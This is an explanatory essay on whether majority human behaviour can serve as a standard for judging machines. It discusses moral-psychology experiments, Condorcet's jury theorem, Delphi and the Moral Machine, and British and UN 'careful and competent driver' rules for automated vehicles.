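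Drivers can keep to a speed limit without accepting it. Only 2% of articulated lorries exceeded the limit on motorways, compared with 36% on single carriageways. The department suggests that this is partly because the law requires lorries to carry a device that holds them to 56 mph. A tester who did not know about the device might think that lorry drivers care more about obeying the limit on motorways.

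### Where people behave better

Judging by these results, people may behave better when they can see who would be harmed and when doing the right thing requires little sacrifice. The Las Vegas drivers were more likely to yield to a woman in the road than to one at the kerb. The seminary students helped more when they had time. On single carriageways, where few drivers broke the limit, the average speed was 51 mph, well below the 60 mph limit, so most drivers could obey it without slowing down.

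Comparisons between different roads or studies are weak evidence for this because many things differ at once, so experiments that change one thing are more convincing. In three countries, Cohn and colleagues compared wallets containing money with and without a key, which was valuable only to the owner. Including the key raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, which suggests that employees cared about the owner's loss.

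The same experiment gives less support to the idea that people behave well when they give up little by doing so. Adding money to the wallet meant that employees gave up more by being honest, yet more of them contacted the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. How an act makes people look, to themselves or others, seems to matter as well as the harm it does and what they give up. The die-roll experiments fit this explanation, since people could earn more by lying and a false report visibly hurts nobody, but they leave most of the possible gains unclaimed.

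A designer could try to use a human policy only in situations where most people behave well, but intuition is a poor guide to identifying them. Cohn and colleagues found that American employees reported wallets more often when the wallets held more money. The 299 people they asked to predict these results expected employees to report 73% of empty wallets, 65% of those with $13.45 and 55% of those with $94.15. Of 279 leading academic economists, 49% also predicted that the rate would fall as the amount increased, and only 29% predicted that it would rise.

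### Deciding what counts as right

Each of these studies depends on someone's decision about what the right action was. Oregon law required drivers to stop only after a pedestrian had stepped into the crossing. The men in Portland waited on the kerb, so drivers who passed them had not broken the law, and Goddard and colleagues were measuring courtesy. The speed statistics measure only legality, so a driver who speeds to get a badly injured child to hospital counts as an offender. In the street conflicts, pulling an aggressor away counted as intervening, but the list of qualifying acts did not include phoning the police.

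Such decisions can change which behaviour is in the majority. Cohn and colleagues counted a wallet as reported only if somebody emailed its owner. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could recover the wallets. The email rate was similar to the original, but the recovery rate was much higher, because many employees had kept the wallet safe without writing to the owner. A human policy based on emails would count these employees as having ignored the loss.

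This makes the majority assumption difficult to use even where it is true, because a tester must already know which actions are right to check it. The human policy would save work only if the tester could check a few situations and trust the majority in many similar ones. However, what most people do can differ between very similar situations, such as finding an empty wallet and finding one with $13.45 in it, or being on the same street at noon and at midnight.

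## Whether majority behaviour shows what machines ought to do

A majority can be right far more often than its individual members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785, and his theorem gives a reason to trust common behaviour even where only 60% of people behave well. But the theorem requires people to judge independently, and shoppers and drivers often do not. Some philosophers also object that counting what people do cannot show what they ought to do.

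### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. One option is correct, and each member picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. If k is the number of people who are right out of an odd number n, the probability that the majority is correct is

Σ (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

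| Number of people | Majority correct if p = 0.6 | Majority correct if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If each of 25 people has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, 15 of them are right on average. The majority is wrong only if at least three fewer are right, which seldom happens when their errors are independent. By the same arithmetic, when p = 0.4 the majority is less likely to be right than one person.

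The 85% applies before anyone counts the votes. After the count, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin, as it does in the formula that Wu and Lin borrowed. If p is 0.6 and the tester initially thought both answers equally likely, that probability is 99% for a split of 18 to 7 but only 60% for a split of 13 to 12, the same as from asking one person.

The theorem assumes that one option is correct whatever the group decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), this does not require moral facts that exist independently of human minds; a standard that a society settled before the vote would be enough. But the theorem cannot support the claim that an action is right because most people do it. At most, it shows that a majority can be good evidence of which option is correct.

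It also assumes that votes are attempts to find the correct answer. A driver doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone may well think that people should keep to the limit, so a tester who counts the speeding as a vote against the limit misreads the driver's behaviour.

### Copying and shared mistakes

People in a crowd watch one another. In a classic model of this, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. In the supermarket, the leader could be the first of 25 shoppers to reach an injured person. Suppose the first shopper is right about what to do 60% of the time. Each of the others copies the first shopper half the time and otherwise judges alone, also with a 60% chance of being right.

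If the first shopper is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.8 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the majority is almost certain to be right. If the first shopper is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.3, and the majority is right only about 1% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 60% of cases, so the majority of 25 shoppers is no more reliable than a single shopper.

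Adding more shoppers would not help, because a very large crowd follows a mistaken leader whenever (1 − c) × 0.6 is below one half, where c is the probability of copying. This happens when c is greater than one in six.

Votes can be dependent even if the voters never see each other, because people often face the same misleading circumstances. Suppose three-quarters of injured people look injured, and each shopper does the right thing for them with probability 0.7. The other quarter smell of alcohol, so most shoppers assume they are drunk, and each does the right thing with probability 0.3. The average probability is still 0.6, but the majority of 25 shoppers is now right in 74% of cases instead of 85%, and adding more shoppers cannot raise this above 75%. When the injured person smells of alcohol, the majority is right less than 2% of the time.

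A tester could try to restore independence by recording the smell of alcohol as part of the state. Within that state the shoppers' errors may be independent, but each shopper is more likely to be wrong than right. If the tester leaves the smell out, shoppers are right more often than not, but their errors are linked. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, showed that this conflict is general. A fuller description of the circumstances makes independence more plausible and competence less plausible.

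Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) called voter independence "notoriously violated" and proved a more modest theorem. It allows for circumstances that mislead people, provided that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally strong misleading ones. The supermarket example meets this condition. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%. For a human policy, more footage therefore helps only up to a limit, which depends on how often the situation misleads people.

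### Custom and legitimacy

Ordinary behaviour also contains practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of drivers pulling out of a side street. In some places they move straight into the traffic, because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Where drivers don't expect it, the same manoeuvre could cause a crash. Local drivers know what others on the road expect, and a machine could learn this from recordings.

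In this example, common behaviour helps make the action right because other people rely on it. By contrast, stopping to help an injured person would be right even if nobody else did.

Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They point out that it might have learned to jostle people if it had watched a crowded New York street. Someone had to choose suitable pedestrians for it to learn from, and that choice required a view of good behaviour that did not come from watching pedestrians.

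Another argument for following the majority is that a few designers should not impose their values on everybody else. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) adds that in a democracy, public support is a reason for a policy, though not a decisive one.

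Letting philosophers decide would not remove the problem. Savulescu and colleagues note that philosophers disagree with one another and that the wording of a question affects their intuitions too. They warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as philosophers, relabelled part of the ETHICS benchmark, a set of moral test questions for language models. They disagreed with the crowd workers on 19% of the pairs meant to test utilitarianism. The task was to choose the more pleasant of two situations, and philosophers may not be better at this than anyone else.

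However, recordings of shoppers provide little of the legitimacy that these arguments require. A shopper who hurries past an injured person and later feels ashamed has not endorsed hurrying past. Nobody told the shoppers that their behaviour would count as a vote, and they had no chance to dispute the result.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality describe how things are and then begin to say how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Kim and colleagues accuse some research on machine ethics of taking the same unexplained step. Their example is the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong.

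A defender of the human policy can repair the argument with an extra premise:

1. Most people stop for an injured person.
2. In situations like this, what most people do is right.
3. Therefore, stopping is right.

The argument is now valid, but its second line, a version of Wu and Lin's majority assumption, is a moral claim. More footage can make the first line more certain, but it does not support the second. Kim and colleagues reject a broader premise, that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences and values, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Wu and Lin's narrower assumption, about decisions that do not depend on a person's goal, is easier to defend, but deciding which situations it covers takes ethical judgment.

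Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour. An ethical principle sets a condition that an action must meet, and observation shows whether the action meets it. Their generalisation principle requires that a person's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. For a person a with reasons C and an action A, they write

◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

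The part in the outer brackets describes a world in which everybody takes those reasons to justify the action, while the reasons still apply to a and a still acts on them. P means that such a world is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it is possible.

For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might stop making way, and the siren would no longer save time. Researchers can ask or observe drivers to find out whether they would react this way. If they would, using the siren on every trip is wrong, even if most ambulance drivers already do it.

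The shopping robot shows a difficulty with this approach. Driving past an injured person saves time however many others do the same, so the generalisation principle does not rule it out. Another of the paper's principles would rule it out, because it requires an action to produce at least as much expected benefit, for everyone affected, as any other ethical action available. But the software can apply that principle only if somebody has specified that an injury matters more than 30 seconds of shopping time, and Wu and Lin worried that designers might forget to.

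### What people do and what they approve of

In their 1990 research on littering, Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren distinguished descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people commonly approve of). They found that people dropped more litter where the ground was already littered. Most of those people would probably have said littering was wrong.

A human policy records only descriptive norms, or what people do, and these can conflict with what people think ought to be done. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of participants preferred that driverless cars save as many lives as possible in a crash. The participants also rated their willingness to buy different cars from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice its occupants and 50 for one that would protect them. An oracle based on purchases would therefore favour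 the protective car, while one based on the participants' moral preferences would fail it for letting more people die.

It is not clear that testers should always prefer what people approve of to what they do. The "careful and competent" driver in British law on automated vehicles is a standard based on approval, because many real drivers fall short of it. But Savulescu and colleagues give more weight to behaviour when it conflicts with what people say. In one survey they cite, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The comparison is imperfect, since women who receive a diagnosis have usually chosen to be tested. Still, people may understand a decision better when they face it. They may also behave worse than they think they should, and the size of the gap does not show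 which explanation is right.

Approval can be mistaken as well. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the beliefs that women should be subordinate and that white people were superior were once widespread, and in some cases almost universal. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, give the examples of slavery in the United States and present-day prejudice against Roma, which most people in some parts of Europe share. An oracle that followed the majority of free people in a slave state might have reported sheltering someone who had escaped slavery as a fault. In South Carolina and Mississippi, enslaved people outnumbered free people in 1860, so the claim that most people there accepted slavery depends on whether enslaved people are counted.

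The jury theorem helps explain how so many people could be wrong together. Those who grew up in a slave society shared its laws, churches, schools and economic interests, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments. Wu and Lin's queue of recent records would let an oracle follow moral progress, but only after most people had changed their behaviour.

Even a perfect record of good human conduct might be the wrong standard for a machine. In a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues about a runaway train, people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. A stricter standard for machines may be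 justified, for instance because a manufacturer has years to plan what a driver must decide in a second, but it may also be prejudice. Asking a language model instead of the public would not settle the question, since the model may have learned the same bias from human writing.

### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model, Delphi, on moral judgments instead of conduct. Crowd workers made the 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, many of them taken from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Given a short description, Delphi rates helping a friend as acceptable, but not helping a friend spread fake news. It rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, but not killing one to please a child. The public sent more than four million queries to an online demonstration.

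Delphi gave the same verdict as the crowd workers on 92.8% of the examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 when it received no examples. In the earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues called these verdicts "correct". The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), described the 92.8% as a match with the crowd workers' labels, which is all the figure measures.

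Talat and colleagues objected to the first version of the project under the heading "The Tyranny of the Mean". They recalled a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was nearly perfect. Averaging moral judgments in the same way is a category error, they argued, because moral questions have no answer that can be checked as the ox's weight could, and the average often just reflects the status quo. They see ethics as something people continually work out through debate and dissent, and they used the phrase "populism without democracy" to describe turning existing judgments into norms that nobody can contest.

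After the contest, the organisers could weigh the ox to check the crowd's guesses. Nobody can check moral judgments this way, so a tester has no direct way to learn whether the crowd's members are right more than half the time, as the jury theorem requires. This does not prove that moral questions lack correct answers, and many philosophers believe they have them.

Talat and colleagues also found judgments in the Delphi project that were not about morality. Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy is health advice, and its verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule. A tester who used such verdicts as an ethical oracle would raise false alarms.

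Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say, whether or not they are right. In the journal version, they add that learning from many people's judgments reduces the influence of researchers' own values but cannot remove that influence. They acknowledge that the judgments came mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

Talat and colleagues had already argued that a system that judges new situations is prescribing norms, whatever its makers intend. This seems too strong, because a prediction that most Americans would call something rude is a description, and it can be accurate even if those Americans are wrong. But calling the predictions descriptive is no defence once somebody uses them to decide what a machine should do. Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written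 stories, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games. A tester who failed a robot because Delphi classed its action as wrong would also be treating a description as a norm.

The journal version also tests Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 social groups to produce about 8,000 statements, such as one that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been accurate descriptions of an unjust world. The researchers counted every disagreement as a bias, so they judged what Delphi had learned from the crowd by a principle that did not come from the crowd.

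Extra training on judgments about topics where Delphi had made mistakes reduced the two rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. In another version, the researchers added ten explicit moral rules, including one against killing. This version splits a description such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and collects verdicts on them from both Delphi and the rules. It then takes its answer from the set of verdicts with the fewest serious contradictions. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics has to both adjust principles to fit judgments about cases and reject popular judgments that conflict with justice.

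Researchers often score a model by its agreement with a reference answer, as the Delphi project did. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched. *Beyond Verdicts* argues that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. For the supermarket robot, a test of reasonableness could pass both calling staff and kneeling to help, but someone would still have to decide that driving past is unreasonable.

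### The Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing somebody. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected more than 40 million data points and published their analysis in 2018. As Savulescu and colleagues summarise it, people around the world shared nine preferences. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also preferred to spare those with high social status, those who were not overweight, and women.

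These preferences varied in strength across three clusters of countries. People in the Western cluster had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young than for saving people who were obeying the law. In the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, high social status mattered nearly as much as youth. A car designed to follow each region's majority would have to change its priorities when it crossed certain borders, while one designed to follow the worldwide majority would go against the local majority in some places.

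The visitors were also not a representative sample. They chose to take part, and most of the roughly 490,000 who answered questions about themselves were young, educated men. Savulescu and colleagues are fairly confident in the results anyway, because thousands of people from other groups took part and no demographic factor reversed any of the nine preferences. This makes differences between men and women, or young and old, within the sample less of a concern, but it is weaker evidence about people who would never visit such a website.

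Awad and colleagues suggested the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. Savulescu and colleagues object that the strength of a preference is a poor test of whether machines should follow it. Smaller studies have found that many people would save compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminate by race. The Moral Machine did not ask about race, but if it had, no majority, however large, would have justified building the result into cars. Kim and colleagues argue that leaving race out of the scenarios was already an ethical choice.

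Savulescu and colleagues' alternative, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts Rawls's idea to public policy. Policymakers first collect public attitudes through surveys and citizens' juries. They then screen out answers that depend on the wording of the question, a passing mood or obvious prejudice, and check whether people's behaviour matches what they say. They compare the remaining attitudes with the main ethical theories. An attitude gains support from each theory consistent with it, but policymakers should ignore an attitude that conflicts with every reasonable theory, however popular it is.

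The table shows how three of the Moral Machine preferences fare. Contractualism here means choosing the rule people would want if they did not know which person in the crash they would be.

| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Strict Kantian equality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports | Supports | Rejects | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save younger people | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large | Rejects | Needs more deliberation |
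| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Ignore |

In the first row, strict equality would mean tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, so that everyone had the same chance of being saved. In a survey that one of the three authors helped to run, only 2 of 109 people chose the coin toss.

The procedure explains why a popular preference for saving women should not count while one for saving more lives should. But its result depends on which theories the policymakers admit. Savulescu and colleagues favour those that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, and accept that a policy based on theories far from public opinion would lose some legitimacy. They have no ready method for handling preferences that some theories support and others reject, such as the preference for saving the young. Deliberation is also slow, so no committee could apply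 the procedure separately to each of the thousands of states in a human policy. A committee could write general rules for a tester, but these would amount to the written specification that Wu and Lin hoped to avoid.

### Three uses of majority behaviour

A tester could use majority behaviour to define what is right, to provide fallible evidence of what is right, or to choose which cases a human should review. A made-up test with 1,000 situations, each with one right and one wrong action, illustrates the difference. Most people do the right thing in 900 situations and the wrong thing in 100. The robot differs from the majority in 45 of the 900 and 5 of the 100. It therefore commits 140 faults, 45 where the majority is right and 95 where the majority is also wrong.

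If the majority defines what is right, the tester fails the robot in 50 situations, including the 5 where it behaved better than people, and passes the 95 faults it shares with them. Worse, the tester can never discover these errors, because the majority is right by definition. Defining right this way comes closest to working for conventions such as driving on the left.

The same records are useful but uncertain evidence. When the robot differs from the majority, there is a 90% chance that it is at fault (45 out of 50), and when it agrees, there is still a 10% chance (95 out of 950). The law or an ethical principle can outweigh evidence of this strength. Real records do not come with these percentages. A tester should trust the majority more if people acted separately, noticed what was happening and had nothing to gain by behaving badly.

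Using the records to prompt a review requires the weakest assumption, that unusual behaviour deserves a second look. Reviewers would examine the 50 situations where the robot differed from the majority, find 45 faults and clear the other 5 cases. If they also examined a random sample of 50 situations where it agreed, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one of the shared faults. They would examine 100 situations instead of 1,000, but they would need to recognise a fault that most people commit.

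## Vehicle regulation: a human standard above the average driver

Regulators already judge automated vehicles against human behaviour, so they have had to decide which humans to use. The law in Great Britain uses "careful and competent human drivers", whom the government considers better than the average driver. If regulators based the standard on how British drivers actually drive, they would have to accept a good deal of speeding.

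### Three possible standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. They asked for views on three standards:

- Option A: as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- Option B: as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning one for which the driver is to blame
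- Option C: safer overall than the average human driver

Option C depends heavily on the worst drivers. Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers have one crash per million miles, while the other five, who drink or look at their phones, have 20. The average is 1.95 crashes per million miles. A vehicle with 1.5 would crash 23% less often than the average, but 50% more often than 95 of the 100 drivers. In this example, following the majority sets a higher standard than following the average. This isn't always true, because on some British roads most drivers exceed the speed limit.

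Option B judges drivers by results, which depend partly on luck. If everyone who follows too closely had a 5% chance of causing an accident each year, 60% of them would still have a clean record after ten years.

Option A describes how a person drives, in words British criminal law already used. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. A court does not have to count how many others drive the same way, so if every driver in a street were reading messages at the wheel, all of them could be guilty.

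Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points, and some thought all three standards were too low. The commissions left the choice to ministers in their joint report of January 2022. The government of the time then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

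### The careful and competent driver in British law

Parliament wrote the standard into the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Section 2, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

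The Act defines safety and legality separately. A vehicle travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore allows some risk of infractions, and somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. The transport secretary must consult representatives of manufacturers or operators, road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles before they take effect.

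In its June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposed a draft standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, and no higher. It explained that the average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who have the skills but are not always careful, as well as people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

The draft contains ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards early and driving predictably. The Department decided against a numerical target, partly because automated vehicles have not yet driven enough in Britain to be tested against one. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was no worse.

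Under the tenth principle, anyone who compares a vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, should take the data from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The Department's three conditions address how to select the data, which Wu and Lin did not explain when they asked for data on ethical behaviour.

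The first two conditions concern the driver's state. A researcher can often check for distraction with a camera pointed at the driver's face, without deciding how the driver should have behaved. The third condition concerns the behaviour itself, so researchers cannot use the selected data to test the rules used to select them. If a researcher removes everyone who speeds, the remaining drivers keep to the limit by definition, and the researcher learns nothing new from their compliance. The data are more useful where the rules leave room for judgment, for instance on how early to slow down for a child near the kerb.

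The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In October, the industry association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament then had to approve the final text.

### Too vague or too low

Before drafting the principles, the government asked members of the public what they thought of the standard. Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately (Department for Transport, *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, 2026).

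The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Participants became more favourable when they understood that the benchmark was higher than the average driver, which the researchers illustrated with a graph of driving quality. The result is therefore better evidence of support for the standard as the researchers explained it than for the wording in the Act. The sample was also too small and unrepresentative to show what the British public thinks.

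Several participants called the wording "vague" or "woolly". One said that 15 people had 15 different opinions about its meaning. Some non-drivers in Stirling wanted it to mean the top 5% of drivers, while others thought half of all drivers were already careful and competent. Most participants who drove believed that the majority of British drivers met the description. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they spoke of frequent crashes and impatient drivers.

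These disagreements would matter to a tester. A vehicle that drives as well as the median driver fails if the benchmark means the top 5% of drivers, but is on the borderline if it means the top half.

Others thought that any human standard was too low for a machine. One non-driver in Norfolk said the benchmark should not depend on what humans do. People who answered the government's earlier call for evidence made a similar objection, arguing that an automated vehicle can look in every direction and does not get tired. The Department replied that nobody had defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent". Respondents listed many of the same behaviours for a higher standard as for the careful and competent one. techUK supported the proposed level and called it "genuinely demanding".

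In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne criticised the wording of individual principles. Under the draft, vehicles should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others at greater risk, which they thought was weaker than the standard the principles are meant to express.

Workshop participants described good driving in terms of anticipating hazards, leaving space and letting people out at junctions, and rarely in terms of casualty figures. Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" to "careful and competent". Participants accepted the human standard but wanted somebody independent to apply it. When asked afterwards which single kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

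### A reference driver in code

The same standard appears in international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum voted on 24 June 2026 for the first global regulation on fully automated driving systems, which requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The vote did not bring the regulation into force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members object, which would take 13 objections.

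The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the members who voted were unanimous and that a UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. In a separate vote, 13 countries, including the United States and China, added the same rules to a second agreement.

The regulation leaves open how to measure a competent and careful driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver (a model of a human driver) or assess its behaviour directly. Another version of the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats no approach as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore test similar vehicles against quite different standards of driving.

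An older rule, UN Regulation 157, contains two reference drivers precise enough to run as software. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. One of its test situations is a cut-in, where a slower car from the next lane moves in front of the automated one. The first reference driver works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
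2. Once the other car leaves this zone, the model waits 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake.
3. It then brakes if the time to collision, the gap divided by the difference in speed, is below 2 seconds.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and stays there.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and the other car at 20 (45 mph). The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15-second wait, and by about 9.5 metres more while the model brakes to the other car's speed. The model can therefore avoid a crash only if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car left its zone.

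| Gap when the other car leaves its zone | Gap when the model starts to brake | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 3.5 m | Crashes |
| 20 m | 8.5 m | Crashes |
| 25 m | 13.5 m | Avoids the crash with 4 m to spare |
| 40 m | 20 m | Avoids the crash with 10.5 m to spare |

If an automated car crashes after another vehicle cuts in 25 metres ahead, the tester can count the crash as a fault, because the reference driver would have avoided it. If the vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, the tester can treat the crash as unpreventable.

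Unlike the human policy, the model doesn't require records of people in exactly the same situation, because it calculates what a driver would do at any combination of speeds and distances. But the verdicts depend on the numbers in the model. If the wait were half a second shorter, the reference driver could avoid a crash from 16 metres, and every cut-in between 16 and 21 metres would change from unpreventable to preventable.

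### Checking the reference drivers against people

The regulation gives no reasons for the values in the first model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both reference drivers with real people, using recordings of everyday driving by more than 3,000 American volunteers. They narrowed 685 dangerous cut-ins to 38 near-crashes that they could reconstruct in detail. They left out cases where distraction had contributed, and cases where the driver had swerved, since the models can only brake.

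For each near-crash, the researchers removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction and let the car continue at a constant speed until the model braked. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

The first model reacted in 34 cases. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, and its median delay was 0.5 seconds. It crashed in three cases where the human had not, which is 12.5% of the 24 cases where braking was necessary. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 3% and 32%.

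All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model waits 1.15 seconds however urgent the situation is. Suppose the side of the other car is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the car leaves its zone. If it drifts across at 0.5 metres per second, it will be 10 centimetres over the line when the wait ends, but at 1.5 metres per second it will be 1.25 metres over. Human drivers can see when a car is moving sideways faster and respond sooner.

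The second reference driver predicts where both cars are going and adjusts its braking to the risk. It did not crash in any of the 38 cases. It braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of them, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. The median difference across all the cases was 0.7 seconds. In one case, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues doubt that a competent driver would brake for every small sideways movement.

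As oracles, the two models would make opposite errors. The first would miss faults, because a tester could excuse an automated car for a crash that ordinary drivers avoid. The second could raise false alarms. It might avoid a crash after a sudden cut-in only because it had already braked for a harmless wobble, so the tester would blame the automated car for a crash that even a careful person could not have prevented.

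Studying near-crashes favours the human drivers in the comparison, because by definition they all avoided a collision. This probably made little difference, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average drivers, or even worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. That makes it more worrying that the first model usually braked later than these drivers did.

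An earlier study had tested the models only on everyday motorway traffic. A regulator relying on such data could miss the problem, because a slow reaction rarely matters when nothing is going wrong.

### An attentive driver and a driving examiner

In 2022, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described the company's own reference driver, a model of a person who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. They based its response times on recordings of real traffic conflicts and let those times vary with how each conflict developed, which Regulation 157's first model does not do.

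The researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with this driver replacing the person who had to respond to another road user's mistake. The simulated driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Waymo built both the system and the standard, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

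Waymo's results from real roads are measured against a weaker standard, the average human driver. The *Automated vehicles* consultation cites a company study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in which the fleet had 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers. It also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Another study, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The Department concluded that these vehicles do better on average than an "average human driver".

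Whether they also beat careful drivers depends on how many crashes the worst drivers cause. In the earlier example, the average was 1.95 crashes per million miles, and the rate for the 95 better drivers was 1. An 85% reduction from the average would give 0.29, well below both rates. A 40% reduction would give 1.17, which is better than the average but worse than most drivers' rate.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a standard for automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in the British workshops had similar ideas, and one of them, a driving instructor for 22 years, proposed experienced instructors as the benchmark. British agencies have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess automated vehicles.

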